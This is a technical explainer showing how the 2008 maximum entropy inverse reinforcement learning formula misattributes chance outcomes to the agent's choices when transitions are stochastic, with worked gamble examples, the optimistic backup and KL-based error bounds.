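# Why the 2008 maximum entropy method for inferring rewards goes wrong when outcomes are random

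## Inferring rewards from behaviour when outcomes are partly chance

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function, a rule that scores each situation an agent can be in, from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a solution that a lot of later work builds on. The method assigns a probability to every complete course of events, with higher probabilities for those with higher reward. This works well when each action has one certain result, but when results depend partly on chance, the formula treats the chance as partly the agent's doing, which distorts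 the inferred rewards.

People infer rewards from behaviour because rewards are hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other things, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could state the weights with any confidence. Inferring the weights from how people drive avoids this problem. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe to be the largest published application, a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

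Economists pursue the same aim under the name dynamic discrete choice, partly because knowing what people value makes it possible to predict what they will do after circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so the effect of a tax cut could not be measured directly from past data. Researchers whom Rawat and Rust cite instead estimated car owners' preferences and calculated the effect from those. A distorted reward is harmful in this kind of use because the predictions depend on it, whereas copying the old behaviour in the old circumstances would not have required a reward function.

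### States, actions and chance

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) give the chance of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. An MDP is deterministic if each action in each state always leads to the same next state. A policy π(a|s) gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each state, and a trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions.

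For an agent that starts in a known state s₀, the probability of a trajectory is a product, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write in essentially this form:

P(trajectory) = π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The agent determines the π factors, but its preferences have no effect on the T factors, which describe how the world responds. In the usual version of IRL, the observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, sees some trajectories from a demonstrator, and has to find the reward function.

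### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. A subtler change, called potential shaping, assigns each state an arbitrary number and adds to each step's reward the number of the state entered minus the number of the state left. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for the numbers of the first and last states, so the ranking of policies stays the same as long as all trajectories end in states with the same number.

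More data does not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Demonstrators who choose with some noise reveal a little more, but according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour can at most identify the reward up to a potential of the kind just described.

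Some of this ambiguity is harmless because rescaling and shaping never change the optimal policy, as Gleave and Toyer point out. Other differences between candidate rewards do change it, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses the problem that rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well can lead to different policies once the environment changes.

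### Matching averages

Abbeel and Ng got a useful guarantee without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, measurable quantities such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. The demonstrator's feature expectations are the totals of each feature along a trajectory, averaged over many trajectories. A learner whose policy has the same feature expectations earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are, because average reward is the weighted sum of the feature expectations. If the two sets of feature expectations are instead within a distance ε of each other, and the weights form a vector of length at most 1, the average rewards differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng said explicitly that their method need not recover the true reward.

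Random outcomes don't prevent feature matching. One test world was a 128-by-128 grid in which each attempted move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The learner's policy and the demonstrator's policy faced the same transition probabilities, so chance affected both feature averages in the same way.

Feature matching doesn't determine which behaviour to predict. For example, a walker might choose among three routes that pass 0, 1 and 2 viewpoints, and pass 1 viewpoint per walk on average. Always taking the middle route fits that average, as does tossing a coin between the other two or taking each route a third of the time. Ziebart and colleagues wanted a principled way to choose among such behaviours.

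### The maximum entropy principle and the deterministic formula

They used the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution P, −Σ P log P, measures uncertainty. It is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Under the principle, a modeller chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known facts, since any other choice builds in a preference that the facts do not support. Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification from game theory, which is that this choice minimises the modeller's expected log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what then happens) when an adversary picks the truth from among the distributions that fit. For the walker with an average of 1, the principle gives each route a probability of one third.

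*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes out the optimisation problem. Maximise the entropy over all trajectories, subject to two conditions: the probabilities sum to 1, and the average total of each feature equals the demonstrated one. The solution takes three lines of calculus. Attach a multiplier θ to each feature condition, and one more to the condition on the sum. Set the derivative with respect to each trajectory's probability to zero. What remains is that the log of the probability equals θ · f plus a constant, where f stands for the trajectory's feature totals. Hence

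P(trajectory) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If one reads the multipliers θ as reward weights, then θ · f is the trajectory's total reward, and the formula becomes the 2008 result for deterministic worlds: the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(total reward). Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. The derivation contains no assumption that the agent is maximising anything. The reading of θ as a reward comes afterwards.

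Suppose the walker averages 10/7 viewpoints instead of 1. The formula then gives the three routes probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Each extra viewpoint doubles the probability, so the learned reward per viewpoint is log 2, or about 0.69. In larger problems, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step. It raises a feature's weight when the feature's average is higher in the demonstrations than in the model's own trajectories, and lowers the weight when the average is lower, until the averages match.

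Ziebart and colleagues compared the 2008 formula with an earlier model that assigns each action a probability based on the best total reward still available after it. In their illustration, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One route splits off at the first fork, and the other two separate later. The action-based model divides the probability evenly at each fork, so the route that splits off first gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, only because of where the forks are. The 2008 formula gives each route a third.

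In a deterministic world, the formula is compatible with choosing one action at a time. Gleave and Toyer prove that it gives exactly the distribution over trajectories produced by a policy that values each branch by summing the exponentials of the total rewards of the routes beyond it and taking the log. If one branch leads to two routes and the other to one, all with equal reward, the first branch scores log 2 more. The agent takes it with probability two thirds, and all three routes are equally likely. The proof relies on determinism. When each action has only one possible result, choosing the actions also chooses the trajectory, so a distribution over trajectories describes only the agent's choices.

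The 2008 paper applied the method to a problem it treated as deterministic. It used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, and modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. On withheld trips, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route in 52.98% of cases, against 50.37% for the action-based model. This is decent evidence that the method works on roads, where a turn leads to the expected road, but it doesn't show how well the method works when an action can have more than one outcome.

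### A gamble and a noisy demonstrator

The smallest MDP in which the difference appears has one decision. An agent can decline and receive a sure 0, or accept gamble A and receive either +3 or −5 with equal chance. Accepting yields −1 on average.

The demonstrator is risk-neutral, so it ranks gambles by expected reward alone, but its choices are noisy. Its log-odds of accepting, log(P(accept)/P(decline)), equal the expected reward of accepting minus that of declining, which is −1 here. It therefore accepts with probability 1/(1+e), or 26.9%. A noiseless agent with the same rewards would never accept.

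This way of modelling noise is standard in both fields. For a single decision, the policy that Gleave and Toyer derive reduces to it. Rawat and Rust explain that economists get the same probabilities by assuming that the agent always picks its best action, but that its payoffs include random shocks the observer cannot see. So the 26.9% can represent occasional mistakes or private reasons. Using log-odds also fixes the unit of reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that, without some such convention, larger rewards and more noise can offset each other and leave behaviour unchanged in this whole class of models.

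Gamble A has three trajectories.

| Trajectory | Reward | Agent's factor | Chance's factor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 73.1% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Accept and win | +3 | 26.9% | 1/2 | 13.4% |
| Accept and lose | −5 | 26.9% | 1/2 | 13.4% |

The last two rows are equally probable although their rewards differ by 8. They would stay equally probable under any rewards, because only the result of a fair coin flip separates them.

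Now suppose an observer who does not know the rewards sees the demonstrator accept and lose. One rival hypothesis is that losing is worth +5 instead of −5. Under this rival, accepting has an expected reward of +4, and the demonstrator accepts 98.2% of the time. Accepting and losing is thus about 3.7 times as probable under the rival as under the true rewards, so the observer should multiply the odds of the rival against the truth by that factor. The factor is the same for accepting and winning, because only the choice to accept is evidence about the rewards. That choice suggests that the gamble as a whole is worth more than −1 to the demonstrator. A third hypothesis, on which losing is worth −5 and winning is worth +13, also gives accepting an expected reward of +4 and makes the observed loss exactly as probable as the rival does.

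The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the logs of its policy and transition factors. Gleave and Toyer note that the transition terms do not depend on the reward. They therefore cancel in any comparison between reward functions.

If the gamble is replaced with three buttons that deliver +3, 0 and −5 for certain, the agent controls the result and the deterministic formula applies. An agent with the true rewards presses the −5 button about 3 times in 10,000, whereas under the rival hypothesis it does so 87.6% of the time. A single press of the −5 button now favours the rival by a factor of about 2,700, and an observer who saw one would be right to conclude that the agent probably wanted that outcome.

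The gamble and the button can both end in the same recorded outcome, −5. Whether that outcome reveals a preference depends on how it came about, which the reward alone does not specify. A method that assigns probabilities to whole trajectories scores the agent's actions and the coin's result together, so it needs a way to separate what the agent chose from what happened by chance.

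## The 2008 formula for random transitions and its approximations

Ziebart and colleagues address random transitions in a short passage of their 2008 paper. Equation 3 is the distribution they wanted, and Equation 4 is an approximation that a computer can calculate. The paper's introduction mentions the simplifying assumption behind this approximation.

Equation 3 describes an agent that knows how every gamble will turn out before it chooses. Equation 4 describes an agent that can also influence how gambles turn out. Neither equation describes the demonstrator from gamble A, who knows only the odds and can't change them.

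### Equation 3: fixing the luck in advance

When transitions are random, a trajectory depends on both the agent's actions and chance. The deterministic formula accounts only for the actions, so Ziebart and colleagues treat all the randomness as settled before the agent acts. They define an outcome sample, o, which specifies the next state for every action the agent could take, including those it never takes. Once o is fixed, each action has one certain result, and the deterministic formula applies.

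Equation 3 applies that formula within each outcome sample and averages over the samples. Writing R(ζ) for the total reward of a trajectory ζ, it is

P(ζ) = Σₒ P(o) · I(ζ,o) · exp(R(ζ)) / Z(o)

Here P(o) is the probability of the outcome sample under the true transition probabilities. I(ζ,o) is 1 if the results in ζ agree with o and 0 otherwise. The partition function Z(o) is the sum of exp(total reward) over all trajectories possible under o.

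Gamble A has only two outcome samples, one in which accepting wins and one in which it loses. In the winning sample, the agent faces a sure +3 against a sure 0 and accepts with probability σ(3) = 95.3%, where σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. In the losing sample, it faces a sure −5 against 0 and accepts with probability σ(−5) = 0.7%. The average is

0.5 · σ(3) + 0.5 · σ(−5) = 48.0%

The demonstrator accepts 26.9% of the time. The difference arises because the agent in Equation 3 in effect knows the coin's result in advance. It takes the gamble almost every time the coin will win and almost never when it will lose.

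The coin stays fair in Equation 3. Each sample keeps its probability of one half, so the agent can't accept and win more than 50% of the time. More generally, exp(R(ζ))/Z(o) is never above 1, so Equation 3 never gives a trajectory more probability than the product of its transition probabilities. Equation 3 is wrong because it makes the agent's choices depend on random results that haven't happened yet.

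Ziebart and colleagues did not use Equation 3 because it is generally intractable to compute. Even a small problem with 100 states, four actions in each, and two possible results per action has 2⁴⁰⁰ outcome samples, one for each way to fix the results, and each needs its own Z(o).

### Equation 4: one constant for every sample

To get a formula they could compute, they made two assumptions: that the randomness of transitions has a limited effect on behaviour, and that the partition function is the same for every o. The algebra needs only the constant partition function. If Z(o) always equals some number Z, then exp(R(ζ))/Z is the same in every term and can move outside the sum:

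P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ))/Z · Σₒ P(o) · I(ζ,o)

The remaining sum is the total probability of the outcome samples that agree with ζ. This is the chance that each action in ζ leads where it did, which is the product of the transition probabilities. The result is Equation 4:

P(ζ) ≈ exp(R(ζ))/Z · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The product takes this form only if o has a separate entry for each time step, which the paper does not state explicitly. With a single entry per state and action, an agent that pushed a sticky door twice would get the same result both times, so a trajectory in which the door first stuck and then opened would have probability zero.

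The true probability of a trajectory is the product of its policy factors and its transition factors. Equation 4 has the correct transition factors but replaces the policy factors with exp(R(ζ))/Z, which depends on the rewards of the outcomes as well as on the actions. It can therefore raise the probability of a lucky coin toss, which no policy can do.

On gamble A, declining has weight 1, winning has weight ½e³ ≈ 10.04 and losing has weight ½e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.003. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the last column below.

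| Trajectory | Demonstrator | Equation 3 | Equation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 73.1% | 52.0% | 9.1% |
| Accept and win | 13.4% | 47.6% | 90.9% |
| Accept and lose | 13.4% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Ziebart and colleagues get a policy from Equation 4 by adding the probabilities of all trajectories that begin with a given action (their Equation 5). This policy accepts gamble A 90.9% of the time. Their learning algorithm then runs the policy with the true transition probabilities, which affects the learned reward.

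### Foreknowledge and control

No agent could produce the probabilities in the last column, even if it knew every outcome in advance. Gleave and Toyer point out that if a trajectory includes a transition of probability ε, no policy can make that trajectory occur with probability above ε. With a fair coin, the probability of accepting and winning can be at most 50%, but Equation 4 gives 90.9%.

The normalising constant in Equation 4 is the average of Z(o) over the outcome samples, so Equation 4 is exactly Equation 3 with each P(o) multiplied by Z(o) and divided by that average. This holds without the constant-partition assumption. Outcome samples in which the agent can earn a lot of reward become more probable, and the rest become less probable.

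For gamble A, the partition function is 1+e³ ≈ 21.09 in the winning sample and 1+e⁻⁵ ≈ 1.007 in the losing one, so the assumption that they are equal is off by a factor of about 21. Weighting each outcome by its partition function turns the fair coin into one that comes up winning 95.4% of the time. An agent that faces this biased coin and sees the result in advance accepts 95.3% of the time when the result is a win and 0.7% when it is a loss. Weighted by the biased coin's odds, these rates average to the same 90.9%.

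Gleave and Toyer describe the control differently. If one moves the transition probabilities inside the exponential, Equation 4 becomes

P(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ) + log T(s₁|s₀,a₀) + log T(s₂|s₁,a₁) + …)

In this form, the agent seems to choose its outcomes directly, with a log penalty for improbable ones. The penalty for choosing how a fair coin lands is log 2, or about 0.69, so gamble A becomes a choice between three options worth 0, 2.31 and −5.69.

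The log penalty stays the same however large the prize is. Suppose the gamble pays +10 or −12 instead of +3 or −5. The expected reward is still −1, so the demonstrator still accepts 26.9% of the time. The acceptance rate predicted by Equation 3 rises only to 50.0%, because that equation assumes the agent knows the coin's outcome in advance and so declines almost every time it would lose. The rate predicted by Equation 4 rises to 99.99%.

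### When the assumptions hold

The derivation of Equation 4 does not use the limited-effect assumption. Most plausibly, the assumption is there to make Equation 3 acceptable, since knowing the outcomes in advance does no harm if the agent would act the same way in every outcome sample. On this reading, the method needs both assumptions, and two small variations on the gamble show what happens when only one holds.

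In one variation, a coin flip decides which of two doors hides a prize of +3, and the other door hides nothing. The partition function is 1+e³ in both samples, so Equations 3 and 4 agree exactly. Both predict that the agent finds the prize 95.3% of the time, which is wrong because an agent that doesn't know where the prize is finds it half the time.

In the other variation, the agent chooses between two equally good actions, and then a coin flip adds +3 or −5 to the reward regardless of the choice. Knowing the coin's result makes no difference to the choice, and Equation 3 is exactly right. However, the partition functions for the two coin results differ by a factor of e⁸. Equation 4 still gives each action its correct probability of one half, but it makes the good coin result about 3,000 times as probable as the bad one.

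Both assumptions fail on gamble A but nearly hold when the stakes are small. For a gamble that pays +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, Equation 4 gives an acceptance rate of 50.1%, compared with 50% for the demonstrator and for Equation 3. The stakes are measured relative to the demonstrator's noise, because the noise sets the unit of reward. The same gamble therefore has larger stakes when the demonstrator is less noisy, so the approximation tends to be worst for expert demonstrators who rarely make mistakes.

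The 2008 paper gives no bound on the error and reports no experiment with random transitions. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) call the argument for Equation 4 heuristic, in contrast to the rigorous derivation for deterministic worlds. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the treatment of random transitions as one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks. The trajectory form still appears in textbooks. For example, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) extends the maximum entropy distribution over trajectories to stochastic environments by including the random dynamics.

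### The taxi study

None of this affects the taxi results, because Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP whose actions are 900,000 transitions at intersections. Such an MDP has only one outcome sample, with probability 1, so the partition function is constant and Equations 3 and 4 both reduce to the deterministic formula. In a separate short abstract of the method, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey give the weight-learning rule only for actions with deterministic outcomes.

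The researchers split over 3,000 hours of the drivers' GPS traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips. They described each route with 22 features, which were the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn. To save time, they compared each observed route only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

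The table gives their results on the test trips. The time-based model predicts the fastest route. The maximum margin model looks for weights that make the observed routes beat the alternatives by a clear margin. The action-based model appears twice, once with its most likely route and once with the route that has the lowest learned cost.

| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
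|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum entropy model's lead over the action-based model was statistically significant at the 1% level but modest, at about one and a half percentage points of distance. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the lead to how the models split probability at forks in the road, which does not depend on outcomes being random. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when transitions are deterministic, so the 2010 method that replaced Equation 4 would have given the same figures.

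In real driving, traffic makes the time spent on a road segment unpredictable. The researchers accounted for this by including the expected duration in the cost of each segment, as they explained a year later in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues). They therefore averaged over delays before taking the exponential, which treats delays as a risk-neutral driver would. If they had modelled jams as random transitions and used Equation 4, the model would have favoured drivers who gamble on a clear road.

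### What the 2009 paper changed

The same 2009 symposium paper returned to random transitions. Ziebart and colleagues called their 2008 treatment approximate and offered what they described as an exact approach. They start from an "uncontrolled distribution" Q, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities. For gamble A, Q gives declining one half, and winning and losing one quarter each. They then maximise the entropy of the trajectory distribution relative to Q. This is the same as minimising the KL divergence from Q, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution, they write, is a new recursion for the partition function:

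Z(s) = Σₐ exp( r(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s'|s,a) · Z(s') )

where r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s.

The printed formula can't be right, because in a deterministic world it should reduce to the paper's own deterministic recursion, and it doesn't. The deterministic recursion multiplies exp(r(s,a)) by Z(s'), which is the same as adding log Z(s') inside the exponential, but the printed formula adds Z(s') instead. Suppose one button always leads to an outcome worth +3 and another always leads to an outcome worth 0, so that Z is e³ for the first outcome and 1 for the second. The deterministic recursion gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the better button, whereas the printed formula gives about 190 million to 1.

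Replacing Z with log Z on the right-hand side fixes this. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proves the corrected recursion for a different objective. This recursion averages +3 and −5 before taking the exponential, so it gives the demonstrator's 26.9% on gamble A. The odd formula is therefore very likely due entirely to a missing log.

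But the 2009 objective, taken literally, leads back to the formula it was meant to replace, not to the corrected recursion. Snoswell and colleagues prove that minimising the KL divergence from the transition probabilities, subject to matching the feature expectations, gives exactly the form of Equation 4. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero makes log P(ζ) equal to log Q(ζ) plus the total reward plus a constant, so P(ζ) is proportional to Q(ζ) · exp(R(ζ)). With the true rewards, this again predicts 90.9% acceptance on gamble A.

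The search gives 26.9% only if it is limited to distributions that leave the coin fair, which are the ones some policy could produce. The 2009 paper does not state this restriction. It may well have been intended, since the restricted search yields the paper's recursion with the log restored. The paper's experiments do not settle whether it was, because the driving model was deterministic and the description of the other experiment, on the daily activities of 12,248 people in a time-use survey, mentions no random transitions.

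Snoswell and colleagues see their theorem as a rigorous justification of the 2008 model. It removes the need for both assumptions, because Equation 4 is the exact answer to a well-defined problem. However, that problem only penalizes the distribution for changing the coin's odds and doesn't prevent it from doing so. Snoswell and colleagues also suggest reading the distribution as a policy that varies over time. This reading doesn't hold in general, because no policy can make the fair coin in Gamble A win 90.9% of the time.

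In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues describe the earlier method's problem mostly as foreknowledge, placing the method in a family of models that assume the agent has information before that information exists. This criticism is accurate for Equation 3. But their formula for the earlier method sums exp(total reward) over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, without dividing by a separate partition function for each future. For gamble A, this gives accepting a weight of ½e³ + ½e⁻⁵ ≈ 10.05 against 1 for declining, which is Equation 4. Assuming foreknowledge raises the probability of accepting from 26.9% to 48.0%, and also assuming control over the coin raises it to 90.9%.

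## How the formula turns chance into choice

The 2008 distribution (Equation 4) splits into action factors, one for each choice the agent makes, and outcome factors, one for each result. For a real agent, the outcome factors would be the transition probabilities T(s'|s,a), but in Equation 4 they differ from T. Calculating them shows exactly how much control over chance the formula gives the agent.

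### Splitting the distribution step by step

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the trajectory. Let Z(s) be the total weight of everything that can happen from state s onwards, where the weight of a continuation is exp(its total reward) times its transition probabilities. In a final state, Z(s) is the exponential of that state's own reward. In every other state,

Z(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) · Σₛ′ T(s'|s,a) · Z(s')

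Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s,a)

where r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Write V(s) for log Z(s). In gamble A, V is 3 after a win, −5 after a loss and 0 after declining.

The action factors and outcome factors of the 2008 distribution are

π(a|s) = Z(s,a) / Z(s)

P(s'|s,a) = T(s'|s,a) · exp V(s') / Σₛ″ T(s''|s,a) · exp V(s'')

Multiplying the factors along a trajectory verifies this. Each step contributes T(s'|s,a) · exp(r(s,a)) · Z(s')/Z(s), and each Z(s') cancels against the denominator of the next step. This leaves the exponential of the total reward, times the product of the transition probabilities, divided by Z(s₀), which is Equation 4.

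The outcome factors P(s'|s,a) are usually called the posterior dynamics. They are the true transition probabilities reweighted by exp V(s'), so if one outcome's V is one unit higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e. The deterministic formula uses the same rule to make better routes more probable, but here the rule also applies to outcomes that the agent doesn't choose.

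In gamble A, the rewards for winning and losing differ by 8, so the reweighting multiplies the odds of winning by e⁸, or about 2,981. If the agent accepts, the formula gives the fair coin a 99.97% chance of landing on the winning side. The 95.4% given earlier for the same coin also counts the times when the agent declines.

No policy can produce such trajectories, because even a policy that depends on the time or the full history leaves the outcome factors equal to T. A policy could reproduce the 2008 distribution only if the posterior dynamics equaled T after every action. This requires all the possible next states for a given action to have the same V, which is always true when the action has only one possible result but is true only by coincidence when results are random.

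If the starting state is random too, the formula reweights it in the same way. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that the model's starting distribution shifts along with its transitions, so agents appear to begin in favourable states more often than they do.

### A filter that keeps the lucky

Levine's tutorial covers control as inference, an approach that treats the search for good behaviour as a question about conditional probability. It derives the 2008 distribution in a different way, which shows that conditioning can shift the odds of a coin flip even though the coin itself is unchanged.

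Levine starts with an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. He attaches to every time step a yes-or-no "optimality variable", which is yes with probability exp(reward), and then finds the distribution of trajectories given that all of these variables are yes. The rewards must be zero or negative for exp(reward) to be a probability, but subtracting a large enough constant from all of them ensures this without changing the result.

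For gamble A, subtracting 3 from each outcome's reward makes winning worth 0, declining −3 and losing −8. If 10,000 agents decide at random whether to accept, about 5,000 decline, 2,500 accept and win, and 2,500 accept and lose. The filter keeps all 2,500 winners, about 249 of the agents who declined, and roughly one of the losers. Of the roughly 2,750 agents it keeps, 90.9% accepted the gamble, and almost all of those won.

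The coin was fair throughout, but the survivors look like skilled gamblers because the filter selected for both luck and choice. Filtering does no harm when each action has only one possible result, because it can then select only for choice. When results are random, it is a mistake to treat the survivors' acceptance rate as a policy, because that rate also reflects luck.

According to *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), conditioning in this way assumes that the next state will "conspire" with the agent to make good outcomes more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artefact of exact inference in the model. That is true for ordinary agents, but the same mathematics would correctly describe an agent that really could influence its outcomes, subject to a suitable penalty.

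### The optimistic backup

Taking logs of the recursion for Z gives a rule for valuing actions. Let Q(s,a) be log Z(s,a). Then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

where the expectation uses the true transition probabilities. The policy takes each action with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). A rule of this kind, which computes the value of an action from the values of the states that follow, is known as a backup. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 algorithm performs exactly this calculation without the logs. Its backward pass adds up exponentiated rewards, weighted by transition probabilities, and divides to get action probabilities.

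A risk-neutral agent with the same noise would use

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

which is the backup in Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 method. The formula for V is the same in both cases. It takes a soft maximum over actions, which is appropriate because the agent chooses its actions. The 2008 backup also takes a kind of soft maximum over outcomes, which the agent does not choose.

Levine compares the two backups and calls the exponential one optimistic. If one possible next state has a very high value, it dominates the result, even when other likely states have extremely low values. An agent that followed this backup would take very dangerous actions if they had some chance of a high reward. Levine concludes that the basic model is often poorly suited to random transitions.

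Accepting gamble A is worth log(½e³ + ½e⁻⁵) = 2.307 under the optimistic backup and −1 under the risk-neutral backup. Declining is worth 0 under both. The logistic function turns these values into acceptance rates of 90.9% and 26.9%, respectively.

Levine's point is clearer when a win is very unlikely. Suppose a lottery ticket gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.001 and −1 otherwise. Its expected reward is −0.989, so the noisy risk-neutral demonstrator buys it 27.1% of the time. Under the optimistic backup, the ticket's value is log(0.001·e¹⁰ + 0.999·e⁻¹) = 3.109, and the predicted probability of buying it is 95.7%. In the posterior dynamics, 98.4% of buyers win.

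### The price of changing the odds

Gleave and Toyer describe a log penalty for making one outcome certain. The exact penalty for any change in the odds, including a partial one, is a KL divergence.

 The exact price for any change in the odds, including a partial one, is a KL divergence.

Write p for the true probabilities of the next state after some action, and q for any other probabilities over the same states. Then

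log E_p[exp V] = max over q of ( E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) )

The left side is the optimistic backup without the immediate reward. On the right side, the agent chooses any odds q and receives the expected value under q minus the KL divergence of q from the true odds.

The proof takes a few lines. Let q* be the posterior dynamics, so that q*(s') = p(s') · exp V(s') / E_p[exp V]. The KL divergence of q from q* is the q-average of log q − log q*. Substituting the definition of q* gives

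KL(q‖q*) = KL(q‖p) − E_q[V] + log E_p[exp V]

and rearranging gives

E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) = log E_p[exp V] − KL(q‖q*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The right side is therefore largest when q = q*, where it equals log E_p[exp V]. The posterior dynamics q* are thus the odds an agent would choose if it could replace p with any q, subject to a penalty of KL(q‖p).

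The table shows the options in gamble A for an agent that has accepted and can now set the coin's chance of winning.

| Chance of winning | Expected reward | KL price | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.131 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.368 | 1.83 |
| 99% | 2.92 | 0.637 | 2.28 |
| 99.97% | 2.997 | 0.690 | 2.307 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0.693 | 2.307 |

The last two rows differ only in the fourth decimal place, with the 99.97% row slightly better. An agent that can avoid a loss of 5, or of 5 million, by giving up at most 0.69 units of reward will do so.

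The identity applies at every step of a longer problem. V(s₀) is the highest total of expected reward plus action entropy minus KL penalties that an agent could reach if it chose both its policy and the odds of every transition. Levine describes the same assumption, that the agent controls both its actions and the dynamics but is penalized for making the dynamics deviate from the true ones. He adds that even a little influence of this kind would lead a sensible agent to remove the unlikely but extremely bad outcomes of risky actions.

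Levine's remedy is to set q, the chosen distribution over outcomes, equal to the true dynamics p. This makes the KL penalty zero, leaving E_p[V], the risk-neutral backup. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction between the exact formulation, which reweights whole trajectories by their exponentiated reward, and the practical algorithms, which fix the dynamics and optimise only the policy.

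### How large the error can be

Setting q = p in the identity also shows that, in a single backup, the optimistic value exceeds the expected value by KL(p‖q*), the divergence of the true odds from the posterior dynamics. This error is never negative, so the optimistic backup never undervalues an action. For gamble A, the error is 2.307 − (−1) = 3.307.

To relate the gap to the spread of V, let ψ(λ) = log E_p[exp(λV)]. This function is 0 at λ = 0, its slope there is E_p[V], and at λ = 1 it equals the optimistic value. Its second derivative at λ is the variance of V under odds proportional to p · exp(λV), which lie partway between the true odds and the posterior dynamics. Integrating twice gives

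gap = ∫₀¹ (1 − λ) · ψ″(λ) dλ

If the spread of V is small, the tilting hardly changes the variance, and the gap is about half the variance of V. If V stays within a range of width w, its variance is at most w²/4 even after tilting, so the gap is at most w²/8, a bound known as Hoeffding's lemma. When an action has only one possible result, both w and the gap are zero.

The next table applies this to fair coin flips, each with an expected reward of −1. The demonstrator accepts each flip 26.9% of the time. For a fair coin, half the variance equals w²/8.

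| Payoffs | Half the variance | Actual gap | Acceptance under the 2008 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 or −1.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 27.0% |
| 0 or −2 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 36.2% |
| +1 or −3 | 2 | 1.33 | 58.1% |
| +3 or −5 | 8 | 3.31 | 90.9% |
| +10 or −12 | 60.5 | 10.31 | 99.99% |

Half the variance is an accurate estimate of the gap in the first row and a large overestimate in the last. For the lottery ticket, it underestimates the gap, giving only 0.06 when the gap is 4.10, because the tilting turns a rare win into a near-certainty. Half the variance is therefore an approximation for small spreads and not a bound. The Hoeffding bound for the ticket is 15.1, which is correct but loose.

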